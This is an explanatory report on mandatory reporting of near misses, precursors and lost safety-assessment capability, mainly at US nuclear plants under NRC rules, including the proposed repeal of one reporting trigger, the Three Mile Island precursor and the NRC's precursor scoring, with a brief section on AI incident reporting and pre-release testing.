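# Mandatory Reporting of Lost Safety-Assessment Capability and Near Misses in High-Risk Technologies

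## What it means to report an event that harmed nobody

Incident reporting is the practice by which the operator of a hazardous technology, such as a reactor, an aircraft or a chemical works, tells a regulator or another outside body that something has gone wrong. The familiar kind of report follows an accident, as when a solvent store explodes at a factory, two workers go to hospital, and the factory notifies the safety inspectorate. Some rules also require a factory to report that its gas detectors were not working for a day, even if no gas leaked and nobody was harmed. During that day, the factory had no means of knowing whether an explosion was coming.

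The legal difference lies in the trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. A harm trigger requires that injury, damage or another listed harm has occurred, while a no-harm trigger does not. If the law contains only a harm trigger, the inspectorate learns of the failed detectors only after the explosion, if at all.

### Four kinds of no-harm event

One hypothetical factory can illustrate each kind. It makes resin in a heated reactor vessel and stores flammable solvent in tanks outside.

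A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of chance or a remaining safeguard. For example, a driver overfills a solvent tank, vapour drifts across the yard towards a man who is welding, and the wind turns before it reaches him. The US National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes a near miss as an almost complete progression of events, in which one more event would have produced the accident.

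A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident and makes that accident more likely. For example, the pump that cools a factory's reactor vessel stops, and the standby pump takes over within a minute. The temperature barely moves, but the event is a precursor because the factory's hazard study lists loss of cooling as the first step towards a runaway reaction. In a paper for the National Academy of Engineering, nuclear safety consultant William Corcoran describes a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one.

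Safety equipment can fail without immediate consequences. For example, an annual test might show that a pressure vessel's relief valve does not open at its set pressure. If the pressure never rose that high during the year, nobody would have noticed the fault before the test.

Loss of assessment capability is the loss of the instruments, tests or people needed to judge how dangerous a system or situation is. The dead gas detectors are an example, because for a day nobody can tell whether the tanks are sound. US nuclear plants already have to report a major loss of this kind.

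The kinds overlap. If the detectors also shut the tank valves automatically, their failure is a failure of safety equipment as well. The National Academy of Engineering's note treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks reactor events by the chance that they would have led to core damage, and it can class broken equipment as a precursor even when nothing else went wrong.

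For someone drafting a rule, these events differ in what the operator must know before it can report them. To recognise a near miss, the operator must judge what would have happened if the wind had held. To recognise a precursor, it needs a hazard study that maps the paths to an accident. It can find the bad valve by testing it, and can tell from a blank screen that the detectors have failed. Failed detectors also weaken every other report. If a little solvent leaked that day, it would disperse unseen, the factory would file nothing, and the lack of reports would look like evidence of safety.

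### Why regulators ask for such reports

Severe accidents are too rare for a regulator to learn much by counting them. Suppose an industry has 50 precursors a year and one accident for every 1,000 precursors, or about one accident every 20 years. If maintenance slips and precursors double to 100 a year, the expected interval between accidents falls to ten years. A regulator that counts only accidents will hardly notice. If accidents occur independently, the chance of a decade without one falls from about 61% to about 37%, so an accident-free decade would be unsurprising in either case. The regulator could see the change within a year by counting precursors, because chance alone would typically move a count of 50 by only about seven.

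The ratio is invented, but it matches the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor, which is a probability of core damage of at least 1 in 1,000. The threshold for an ordinary precursor is 1 in 1,000,000, or higher for some events that disturb a running plant.

All of this assumes that precursors and accidents share causes. The accident rate is the frequency of each kind of precursor times the probability that it leads to an accident, summed over all kinds. If the 50 extra precursors are all of a kind that almost never leads to an accident, the count has doubled but the accident rate has barely changed.

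The idea of a fixed ratio goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who used insurance data in the 1930s to propose 300 no-injury accidents and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* recounts criticism of the statistics behind this pyramid. According to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, the ratio was only an estimate, but people came to call it a law. Later figures vary. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, or between four and five for every harmful one. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

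Precursors within one industry also differ in risk. Hunter (2025) calculates in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that two of the 74 precursors at US reactors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was roughly 67 times the average risk of the other 72. A count of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger unless it weights each report by risk.

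The evidence that near misses and accidents share causes is stronger in individual cases. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) cites the Concorde crash, the Paddington train crash in London and an explosion at a Morton Salt chemical plant. All three followed near misses that involved some of the same events. But investigators found these near misses by looking back from a disaster, which leaves out similar events that were not followed by an accident.

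A precursor is also easier to investigate than an accident. The equipment is usually intact, the witnesses are alive and more willing to talk, and there is less to sue over. But its meaning is open to dispute, because it is evidence both that something went wrong and that the system coped. Engineers at NASA saw foam strike the space shuttle in 65 of the 79 missions for which they had photographs. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, they stopped treating reports of the strikes as warnings and came to regard them as an acceptable risk. In 2003 foam pierced the wing of *Columbia*, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry.

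Operators should also have a duty to report because they know things that regulators and other operators do not. A relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio stuck open and misled the plant's operators for a time. About a year and a half later, the same kind of fault contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering committee recounts that Davis-Besse's managers documented the earlier event and learned from it, but told nobody outside the plant.

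Operators also have reasons not to report these events. Staff fear blame, do not want to report a colleague, or lack the time. A written report of a fault can become evidence in court that the company knew of the danger and did nothing, and the committee observed that some organisations may rely on word of mouth for this reason. Operators can hide a day-long detector failure much more easily than an explosion, so a regulator that wants to know about such failures has to ask for them specifically.

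The net benefit of reporting events that harmed nobody is less certain than its advocates suggest. The committee knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of precursor programmes, although it wrote that it "firmly believes" they can be, and often are, worth their cost. Wei and Heim did not attempt such an analysis for AI.

### The parts of a reporting rule

Any reporting rule has to settle the same eight matters. The right-hand column shows how an inspectorate might do so for the gas detectors.

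| Part | What it settles | Invented rule for the factory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Which kind of event counts | Loss of gas detection |
| Threshold | How serious it has to be | Half the detectors in one area dead for more than an hour |
| Clock | How soon the report is due, and from what moment | A telephone call within eight hours of discovery, a written report within 30 days |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The safety inspectorate |
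| Content | What the operator has to state | Cause, duration, and what the factory did in the meantime |
| Confidentiality | Who else may read it | The inspectorate publishes it without the names of staff |
| Protection from punishment | What the recipient may not do to those who report | No fine for the fault itself if the report is on time |
| Penalty for silence | What a missing or late report costs | A fine for each day of delay |

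The threshold in this example is a reportable action level, which means that the inspectorate sets it in advance, anyone on site can observe it, and meeting it requires a report. Guards walking the yard with hand-held gas meters would be a compensatory measure, a temporary substitute that keeps a lost safety function working, possibly less well. The factory would still have to file a report, and would describe the patrols in it.

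Much of the practical difficulty lies in setting the threshold for reporting. If it is too low, the recipient gets more reports than it can handle. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a US scheme for pilots and others in aviation, received about 2,900 reports a month in the early 2000s and had the resources to log only 15 to 20 percent of them. If the threshold is too high, or the definition too exact, the scheme misses dangerous events that nobody foresaw. Staff at chemical companies have noticed events that their managers would have wanted to know about, but did not report them because they did not fit the programme's definition. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a precise definition may be impossible for a new technology, or for one without a quantitative risk analysis. It advised that even strict schemes may need a way to report severe events that nobody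 had listed.

Companies also use gaps in the wording of rules to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had taken the encryption key along with the data. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

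An early deadline makes a full report difficult, because an operator knows least in the first hours. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe AI incidents, under which the company files a short report soon after discovery and later amends it with what its investigation finds.

### Mandatory and voluntary schemes

The law requires reports in a mandatory scheme, while people or companies choose to report in a voluntary one, often in return for confidentiality or some protection from punishment. Wei and Heim reviewed nine US industries and found that mandatory duties generally cover severe harm, while near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary. They attribute the split to two aims that rarely fit in one system. A regulator needs the power to punish in order to hold companies to account, but a pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Mandatory schemes can also cover harmless events,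 as the NRC's reporting requirements for nuclear plants do.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the usual model of a voluntary scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US airlines, gave the job of running it to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator may not use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to persuade the rest to join. A voluntary scheme also tends to miss the companies with the most to hide, which is a serious weakness if the regulator is worried about concealment.

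Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general was associated with an average 10.1% fall in identity theft complaints, possibly because companies took more care. But a data breach is closer to an event that causes harm than to the failure of a detector. In 2004 the National Academy of Engineering committee listed comparing mandatory and voluntary schemes among the research still to be done. The case for requiring reports of events that harmed nobody rests more on the incentives to stay silent than on a measured effect.

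### Near misses and safety assessment in AI

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only events that lead to harm, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes a "near harm event". Existing AI laws tend to require reports only after harm, with some exceptions. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses comparable to the systems in older hazardous industries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) now includes coverage of near misses and precursors among its criteria for assessing incident reporting.

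A loss of assessment capability is harder to picture at an AI developer than at a factory, because the instruments are tests, software and documents. Before release, the developer runs evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues note that this work covers failures that testers anticipate, under controlled conditions. Once the model is in use, fast automatic filters screen its inputs and outputs, slower ones re-examine anything flagged, and periodic log reviews are meant to find what both missed. These monitors have gaps. In one analysis of cloud services for generative AI, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The developer also writes an argument that the risk is acceptable, which engineers in other industries call a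 safety case when it ties each claim to evidence. That evidence comes from the tests and the monitoring, so if either stops giving usable results, the argument is no longer supported, even though the model runs as before.

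## Nuclear plants that lose the ability to assess an emergency

US nuclear plants must report a major loss of their ability to assess an emergency, even if nothing has gone wrong with the reactor. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii), a plant's operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about any event that causes a major loss of its emergency assessment, offsite response or offsite communications capability. The operator must report as soon as practical, and within eight hours at the latest. This duty dates from 1983, three years after the NRC introduced immediate reporting following the Three Mile Island accident.

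### What a plant has to be able to assess

"Assessment" here means judging an emergency as it unfolds. Each plant's emergency plan sorts emergencies into four levels and lists the conditions that put the plant in each. One condition might be high radioactivity in the reactor coolant, a sign of damaged fuel. For each condition, the plan sets one or more thresholds, called emergency action levels, that staff can check against an instrument reading or a laboratory result. If radioactive material escapes, staff also use readings from vent monitors and measurements of wind speed and direction to estimate the doses that people outside the plant would receive. They then recommend protective measures, such as evacuation, to state and local officials.

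The ability to assess an emergency is different from the safety analysis, which an operator prepares before the plant runs to predict how it would behave in a set of accidents. Errors in that analysis fall under a separate reporting trigger, for unanalysed conditions. Even with a flawless safety analysis, an operator may be unable to tell how much radioactivity the plant is releasing if all its vent monitors fail.

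Offsite response capability includes the sirens that warn nearby residents, the roads they would use to evacuate, and access for fire crews and ambulances. Offsite communications include a dedicated telephone line to the NRC and the plant's links to state officials. In its general guidance on event reporting, the NRC says it wants to know of such losses so that it can consider compensatory measures and better judge what the loss would mean if an accident happened in the meantime.

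The operator telephones the NRC's operations centre. According to *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper sent to the agency's commissioners by its acting executive director for operations, staff then enter the notification in a database, email the relevant specialists and post it on the public website, typically by the next business day. For many other reportable events the operator must also send a written report within 60 days. The regulations don't require one for a loss of assessment capability, so the notification is the only account the operator has to give.

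### Defining a "major" loss

The 1983 rule did not define "major", and for three decades each operator relied largely on its own engineering judgement. According to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)*, a September 2014 supplement to its general guidance, earlier versions of that guidance were unclear about how much degradation counted and appeared inconsistent about when to report. The agency rewrote the relevant part in January 2013, but much of it remained general.

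*Emergency Preparedness Reporting Requirement* (Lewis, 2014), a memo to the NRC's regional offices, described a significant increase in reports under this trigger, many of which did not appear to meet the intended threshold. Overreporting is a plausible response to an unclear rule, since failing to make a required telephone call can be a violation and making an unnecessary one takes little effort. Some operators could also have been missing serious losses.

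In 2013, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed a list of reportable action levels that each plant would adapt to its own equipment and emergency plan. *Reportable Action Levels for Loss of Emergency Preparedness Capabilities* was a draft of NEI 13-01. The NRC endorsed a revised version, dated July 2014, as an acceptable alternative to its own guidance, so operators may use either.

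The regulated companies thus wrote the first draft of the thresholds that apply to them. In 2014 the institute asked for five late changes, but the NRC accepted only one. It refused to let a plant avoid reporting the sudden loss of an emergency centre by pointing to contingency measures or by relying on a makeshift centre that did not meet the required standard.

Under both versions, an operator must report a lost capability only if no method of doing the job remains. For example, an emergency centre with mains power and a backup generator counts as having lost power only when both are out. Many plants have a computer display that gathers the most important safety readings in one place. The operator need not report its failure if the procedures provide for someone to pass on the readings by hand.

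The 2013 draft added a minimum duration of 15 minutes. An event became reportable if, for longer than that, staff could not judge one of the emergency conditions in the plan, or the control room lost the displays it needed to follow an accident, estimate doses or recommend protective measures. The institute chose this limit to exclude momentary losses.

The draft required operators to report an outage once it had lasted more than 72 hours, or as soon as they expected it to last that long, even if a good substitute was in place. This rule covered the plant's two main emergency centres, one for engineers supporting the control room and one for managing the wider response, and the release and weather readings that staff need for dose estimates. The institute based the limit on older NRC guidance, which suggested that equipment in emergency centres should be unavailable for no more than about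 1% of the year, or about 87 hours. It rounded this down to 72 hours to match other NRC reporting criteria.

The 1% was a yearly total, but the 72 hours it was converted to applies to each outage separately. A plant with three 70-hour outages in a year would have been without the equipment for 210 hours, or 2.4% of the year, but would not have had to report any of them if it had a suitable substitute each time.

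The NRC's account of the July 2014 version keeps the 72 hours but does not include the 15 minutes or the 1%, so those two figures belong to the draft. The two versions also differ in other ways.

| What is lost | 2013 draft | July 2014 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every means of judging one emergency condition | Report after 15 minutes | Report if the loss is unplanned. Planned maintenance is exempt for 24 hours; after that it needs a compensatory measure and must restore at least one method by hour 72 |
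| A main emergency centre, through a sudden failure | No report if a suitable compensatory measure is in place in time and the outage stays within 72 hours | Report unless the plant restores the centre within a set time or has a backup centre that meets NRC standards. Other compensatory measures do not count |
| A main emergency centre, through planned maintenance | As for a sudden failure | No report for the first 24 hours, then conditions similar to the draft's |
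| Warning sirens for about 25% of the people in the emergency planning zone, for more than an hour | No report if a federally approved backup is available and the sirens return within 24 hours | The same, but with no time limit if the backup meets the design objectives for the main system |

The final version is stricter than the draft about sudden failures of an emergency centre and more lenient about planned work. The NRC reasoned that an operator who deliberately takes equipment out of service keeps control of the situation, so the agency is unlikely to need to act. This reasoning has some merit, because the operator can choose a quiet day and warn its staff. But if an accident happened ten hours into the maintenance, the staff would be just as unable to classify it as after a sudden failure, and for the first 24 hours the exemption applies even if the plant has arranged no substitute.

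### The test for a substitute

A compensatory measure excuses an operator from reporting only if it is "viable". It has to restore the function in a "reasonably comparable manner", and the plant must have written it into a procedure before the event. The second requirement prevents an operator from improvising a substitute for lost instruments and then deciding that it was good enough.

The draft applies the first requirement loosely. It lets staff treat a hand-collected sample of the gas leaving a vent as an alternative to a vent monitor, provided that the result reaches the control room within about three hours. A monitor gives its reading at once. The Nuclear Energy Institute defended the delay by arguing that staff would have other plant readings and field measurements for their first decisions. It also cited studies and operating experience suggesting that a release large enough to require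 protecting the public is highly unlikely in the first three hours of an accident. The allowance therefore depends on the fact that reactor accidents usually take hours to affect the public. In a technology where harm could follow within minutes, a substitute that took three hours would not be comparable.

The draft also specifies when the time limits start. For planned work, they start when staff take the equipment out of service. For a failure, they start at the time of failure if staff know that time, and otherwise when staff discover the failure. An instrument may fail without staff noticing, so a plant could be unable to assess an emergency for days before any time limit starts.

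NRC guidance appears to conflict on whether a plant must report a loss that began and ended before anyone noticed it. The NRC generally requires plants to report events discovered within three years of their occurrence, but it expects every report under this trigger to concern a continuing condition. The institute's draft listed this conflict as a question for NRC staff.

### A radiation monitor out of service

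The Nuclear Energy Institute illustrated the central test with a plant that has two ways to detect high radioactivity in its reactor coolant. A monitor measures radioactivity in the letdown line, a pipe that draws off some coolant for treatment. Staff can also take and analyse a coolant sample.

Suppose technicians switch the monitor off for maintenance. Staff can still judge the condition by sampling, so the operator does not have to report the outage, however long the maintenance takes. Sampling is slower, and the NRC acknowledges that relying on it could delay the declaration of an emergency. Even so, the NRC does not consider the plant's ability to assess an emergency significantly impaired.

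At 10 a.m. the sampling equipment breaks, leaving the plant unable to tell whether its coolant is dangerously radioactive. Under the draft, the loss becomes reportable at 10.15, and the operator has to notify the NRC by about 6 p.m., even if the coolant is normal throughout. Under the 2014 version, the exemption for planned maintenance would probably not help, because the second failure was unplanned. If the operator had deliberately taken both methods out of service, however, it would have had 24 hours before it needed to report.

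A backup counts only if it measures the same thing as the equipment that failed. In another of the institute's examples, a plant's emergency plan groups high wind, earthquakes, explosions and floods under a single heading, with one threshold for each. If the seismic monitor fails, the operator has to report the loss even though the plant can still assess the other three hazards, because a wind gauge, for example, cannot detect an earthquake.

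Requiring a report only when every method has failed keeps the number of reports down, but it hides the gradual loss of backups. If the coolant monitor and the sampling equipment were each out of service for 1% of the year, independently of each other, both would be out together for about 53 minutes a year. If poor maintenance left the monitor out of service for 20% of the year, or 73 days, the overlap would grow to about 17.5 hours. For most of those 73 days, one more fault would remove the capability altogether, yet the NRC would receive reports only of the overlaps. The operator would still have a legal duty to keep its emergency plan effective, but enforcing that duty depends on an inspector noticing the problem.

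### What operators have reported

The NRC's guidance summarises some past notifications, all of which concern sirens. One plant reported that severe weather had cut the power to 12 of 40 county sirens. Another reported 28 of 54 out of service after an ice storm. Others lost every siren because a county radio transmitter failed or a control panel lost power. In one case staff discovered during a monthly test that none of the sirens worked, so they could have been out of service for weeks.

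These cases also show why the agency was slow to set a numerical threshold. It argued that losing 10% of the sirens in a densely populated area could matter more than losing 50% in a sparsely populated one. The 2014 thresholds are therefore based on the number of people affected instead of the number of sirens lost. Each plant works out in advance which combinations of failures would leave about a quarter of the local population without a warning.

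The guidance also describes a communications failure in which maintenance work severed a fibre-optic cable, and the control room lost both its line to the NRC and its ordinary telephones for about 90 minutes. Plant staff kept in touch with the grid dispatcher over a microwave link, but the NRC considered the loss reportable because the link did not let NRC staff speak directly to the control room. By contrast, a plant that loses its direct line to the state police does not have to report the loss if it can still ring them on an ordinary telephone.

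The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* uses data from 2000 to 2022 to estimate 0.778 notifications per reactor per year under this trigger, or about one every 15 months. This is the highest rate among the 14 categories tabulated, and about three times the rate for unanalysed conditions. The figure includes reports that operators later withdrew. It also combines losses of assessment, response and communications capability, and much of the total may involve sirens, so it does not show how often plants have lost the ability to assess an emergency.

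### The proposal to eliminate the trigger

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to abolish all requirements for immediate notification of non-emergency events, including those for which the institute had written the thresholds. Operators would still have had to notify the agency of a declared emergency.

The commissioners agreed in July 2021 to consider changes, but told the staff not to pursue any that would make resident inspectors, the NRC employees stationed at each plant, take over the operators' work of gathering, checking and passing on information. The staff were also to stop if the benefits did not justify the costs, or if the change would unacceptably reduce the NRC's awareness of what was happening at plants.

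The staff settled on a partial repeal, which Furstenau sent to the commissioners in June 2024. It would eliminate six prompt-reporting requirements, including the one for a major loss of emergency assessment, response or communications capability. It would keep five, including the one for unanalysed conditions, which are plant states that the safety analysis does not cover. The proposal would also let operators submit some of the remaining notifications online.

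Furstenau gave three grounds for eliminating a reporting requirement: the events are not important to safety, they do not call for prompt action by the NRC, or the agency can track them in other ways. These grounds are most convincing for sirens. If an ice storm knocks out half of a county's sirens, a federal agency can do little within eight hours, and the operator has to restore them whether or not it reports the failure. The grounds are less convincing for the loss of every vent monitor because, according to the NRC's own guidance, a notification lets the agency consider compensatory measures.

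The NRC also has fewer other ways to learn about this kind of event than about some others that require a telephone call. Furstenau wrote that ordinary inspections and written event reports would keep the agency sufficiently informed, but the regulations require no written report for a loss of emergency preparedness capability. Without the telephone call, the NRC would depend on its inspectors to notice the loss.

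One NRC staff member formally refused to concur with the proposal, arguing among other things that it would shift the burden of reporting to resident inspectors and reduce openness. The staff member also argued that the staff had not shown how the NRC could stay informed without relying on those inspectors. Furstenau replied that inspectors would not have to gather or communicate anything beyond what they already do. If he is right and operators also stop calling, headquarters will learn of some losses later and may not learn of others. Furstenau accepted part of this, telling the commissioners that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later and that the events would no longer appear on the public website.

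Another staff member proposed keeping this trigger or, failing that, first asking the states, which would have to carry out any evacuation, how its removal might affect their ability to protect the public. Public commenters had already told the NRC that Connecticut and Vermont might themselves require the eliminated notifications. Of the two, only Connecticut has an operating nuclear plant, Millstone, and the staff assumed that its operator would keep making the reports. The agency received 12 public submissions on its 2022 plan, and none changed the staff's recommendations.

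### What the repeal would save

The NRC estimated the net benefit of the whole proposal over the remaining life of the country's reactors at about $3.7 million with a 7% discount rate, or $4.7 million with a 3% rate. A simulation of the uncertainties gave a 90% range of $1.6 million to $6.1 million at the 7% rate. Without discounting, the benefit is $8.1 million over 1,431 reactor-years, or about $5,700 per reactor per year, which the industry and the agency would share. This trigger accounts for about 30% of the notifications that would disappear. If every notification costs the same to handle, removing the trigger would save roughly $1,700 per reactor per year.

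One of the staff's inputs looks inconsistent with the listed total. The staff assumed that each eliminated notification would save 100 hours of an operator's time at $129 an hour, which would save the industry about $48 million over the whole period. But the listed total is $4.0 million, which implies about eight hours per notification. If 100 hours were correct, the financial case for the repeal would be much stronger.

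A more serious weakness is that the calculation assigns no safety value to the notifications. The staff assumed that the repeal would not affect public health in an accident, and listed "improvement in knowledge" among the things it would not affect. Under those assumptions, reports only cost money, and abolishing them yields a net benefit as long as the savings exceed the expense of changing the rules.

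A small safety benefit would be enough to reverse the result. If a severe accident cost $100 billion (a figure invented for illustration), the six requirements would be worth their $5,700 if together they lowered the yearly chance of such an accident at each reactor by about 6 in 100 million. The staff did not estimate whether the requirements lower the risk by that much, and it would be hard to find out. Because the savings are small, the decision depends mainly on whether one believes that prompt knowledge of these losses ever changes what the NRC does.

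The staff also considered keeping the reports but allowing more time for them. Their figures for that option add up to a net cost of about $640,000 at the 7% rate, because operators would still have to write each report and everyone would pay for the change in procedures.

### Where the rule stands in late 2026

According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a list current to 2 February, the agency closed the proposal's docket, NRC-2020-0036, and merged the work into a broader rulemaking on reactor licensing, decommissioning and operational oversight (docket NRC-2025-1138). The broader rulemaking is part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300, which calls for reform of the NRC.

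In February the NRC expected to publish the combined proposal in May 2026 and the final rule in November. By 1 September those dates had slipped to 14 September 2026 and 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's schedule. On that schedule, operators will have to keep reporting these losses within eight hours until at least spring 2027. Neither timetable indicates whether the combined rule would still eliminate this requirement.

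## Nuclear precursors and errors in the safety analysis

Prompt reporting at US reactors began after an accident that had a close precedent 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost water flow to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open when the pressure fell, and coolant kept escaping. About 20 minutes later, the operators stopped the leak by shutting a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

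On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also made by Babcock & Wilcox. This time coolant escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the official inquiry chaired by John Kemeny, a control-room light misled the operators. It showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

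At both plants the operators also misinterpreted the water level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure of the coolant. Normally, a high level means that the reactor has plenty of coolant. But when the relief valve at the top of the tank sticks open, the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, and the steam pushes water up into the tank. The level therefore rises while the reactor is losing coolant.

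The operators at Davis-Besse saw the level rising and interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Those at Three Mile Island had been trained not to let the tank fill up, and they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, defends the Three Mile Island operators in his article *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

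### Where the warning stopped

The National Academy of Engineering's account, in which Davis-Besse's managers told nobody outside the plant, is hard to reconcile with the official inquiry. The President's Commission found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had investigated the 1977 event. People in at least three organisations then recognised the danger:

- At Babcock & Wilcox, an engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would "quite possibl[y], perhaps probabl[y]" have uncovered the core. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer there asked for operators to receive more precise instructions.
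- At the NRC, an official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make the wrong response to such an event.
- At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, an engineer analysed how the water level could rise while the pressure fell. Babcock & Wilcox received his report in April 1978 and took nine months to reply. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety also received it.

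None of these warnings reached the companies that ran the reactors. The President's Commission said the senior engineer's request "fell between the cracks" at Babcock & Wilcox. The manufacturer also failed to tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times, though it knew of these failures.

The operators of Three Mile Island also had a warning from their own reactor, where the relief valve had stuck open about a year before the accident. The plant responded by installing the indicator light that later misled them.

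A warning from outside might not have reached the control room in time anyway. Technical analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and had no instructions on how to do it. Their summaries sometimes took several months to reach designated staff, and could then wait months more for the training department's reviewer. That department held one two-hour class a year on experience at other plants. If Babcock & Wilcox had passed on the Tennessee engineer's concern when it finally replied to him, about two months before the accident, the summary might not have been reviewed by 28 March.

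The regulator already knew about the Davis-Besse incident, so Three Mile Island is weak evidence for simply requiring plants to report more to it. The accident is stronger evidence for assigning someone to judge which reports matter and send the lesson to everyone with the same equipment. The commission thought the senior engineer's warning could have prevented the accident if anyone had heeded it.

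### Telephone calls and written reports

The NRC first dealt with the speed of reporting. In February 1980 it published a rule requiring plants to report 12 types of significant event within one hour. These events included a plant in an uncontrolled condition, a breach of a safety limit and an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The NRC argued that its ability to make timely decisions in an emergency depended heavily on how quickly operators told it what was happening.

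A telephone call within an hour helps the regulator respond to an emergency but comes too early to explain what happened. In 1983 the NRC revised its telephone rule, 10 CFR 50.72, and set requirements for written reports in a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73. Both took effect at the start of 1984. Later amendments separated emergencies from other events and set deadlines of one, four or eight hours for reporting the other events. Plants must now submit the written report within 60 days of discovering the event.

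The two rules often cover the same event at different stages. For example, if a plant's operating limits force it to shut down, the operator must report by telephone when the shutdown begins and in writing after it is complete. For many conditions, the telephone rule uses the present tense ("results in") where the written rule uses the past ("resulted in"), so a condition that has already ended may still require a written report.

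According to the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, the agency uses the reports to respond to emergencies, find safety problems that several plants share, identify precursors and pass on operating experience to the industry. The last three were missing after Davis-Besse. Those three uses do not require a report within the hour. The 60-day limit may also become longer, because the NRC's *Revision of Administrative Requirements (Rule 2)*, a plan for a future rule, includes a review of whether the agency could relax such deadlines.

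### How the NRC scores a precursor

The NRC has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts read every written event report and discard those that are clearly minor. For the rest, they calculate a probability of core damage, using a computer model of each plant that maps the combinations of failures that would cause such damage. The NRC uses one measure when something disrupted the plant and another when equipment was merely out of order.

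If something did disrupt the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the event that occurred)

They treat everything that failed in the event as failed, and give everything else its usual chance of failing. Suppose a plant loses grid power and has two diesel generators, each with an independent 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that staff cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. If both generators started on the day, the probability is still 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 4 in 100,000, because the model does not give the plant credit for its luck. If one generator did fail, the probability rises to 1/50 × 1/10, or 2 in 1,000. (These numbers are invented, and a real model has far more paths.)

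If equipment was out of order but nothing disrupted the plant, analysts calculate the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. For small probabilities, this is approximately:

ΔCDP = (F₁ − F₀) × T

F₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage with the fault, F₀ is the frequency without it, and T is the duration in years. Suppose a broken generator raises the frequency from 1 to 3 in 100,000 per year. If the fault lasts 94 days, the probability of core damage rises by 2 in 100,000 × 94/365, or about 5 in a million, which makes the fault a precursor. If staff find and fix it after four days, the probability rises by only about 0.2 in a million, which is too little to count as a precursor. A fault therefore scores higher the longer it goes unnoticed.

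The NRC's threshold is 1 in a million for an ordinary precursor, 1 in 10,000 for an "important" precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" one. For events that disrupt a running plant, the lowest threshold is either 1 in a million or the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost both its normal feedwater and its condenser while all its safety equipment worked, whichever is higher. This is meant to exclude routine automatic shutdowns.

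### A transformer fire at Waterford

On 21 March 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor shut down automatically. In the NRC's annual report for 2024, Hunter describes what followed. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which should have supplied grid power to one of the plant's two sets of safety equipment, so a diesel generator powered that set instead. Meanwhile, a fault in the feedwater controls sent too much water to the steam generators, which cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger an emergency injection signal. Operators reduced the flow by hand, and the pressure recovered before the emergency pumps injected any water. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

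NRC analysts modelled a reactor shutdown with the second transformer out of action and a partial loss of grid power. They calculated a core damage probability of 6 in a million, which is below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for this type of event, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

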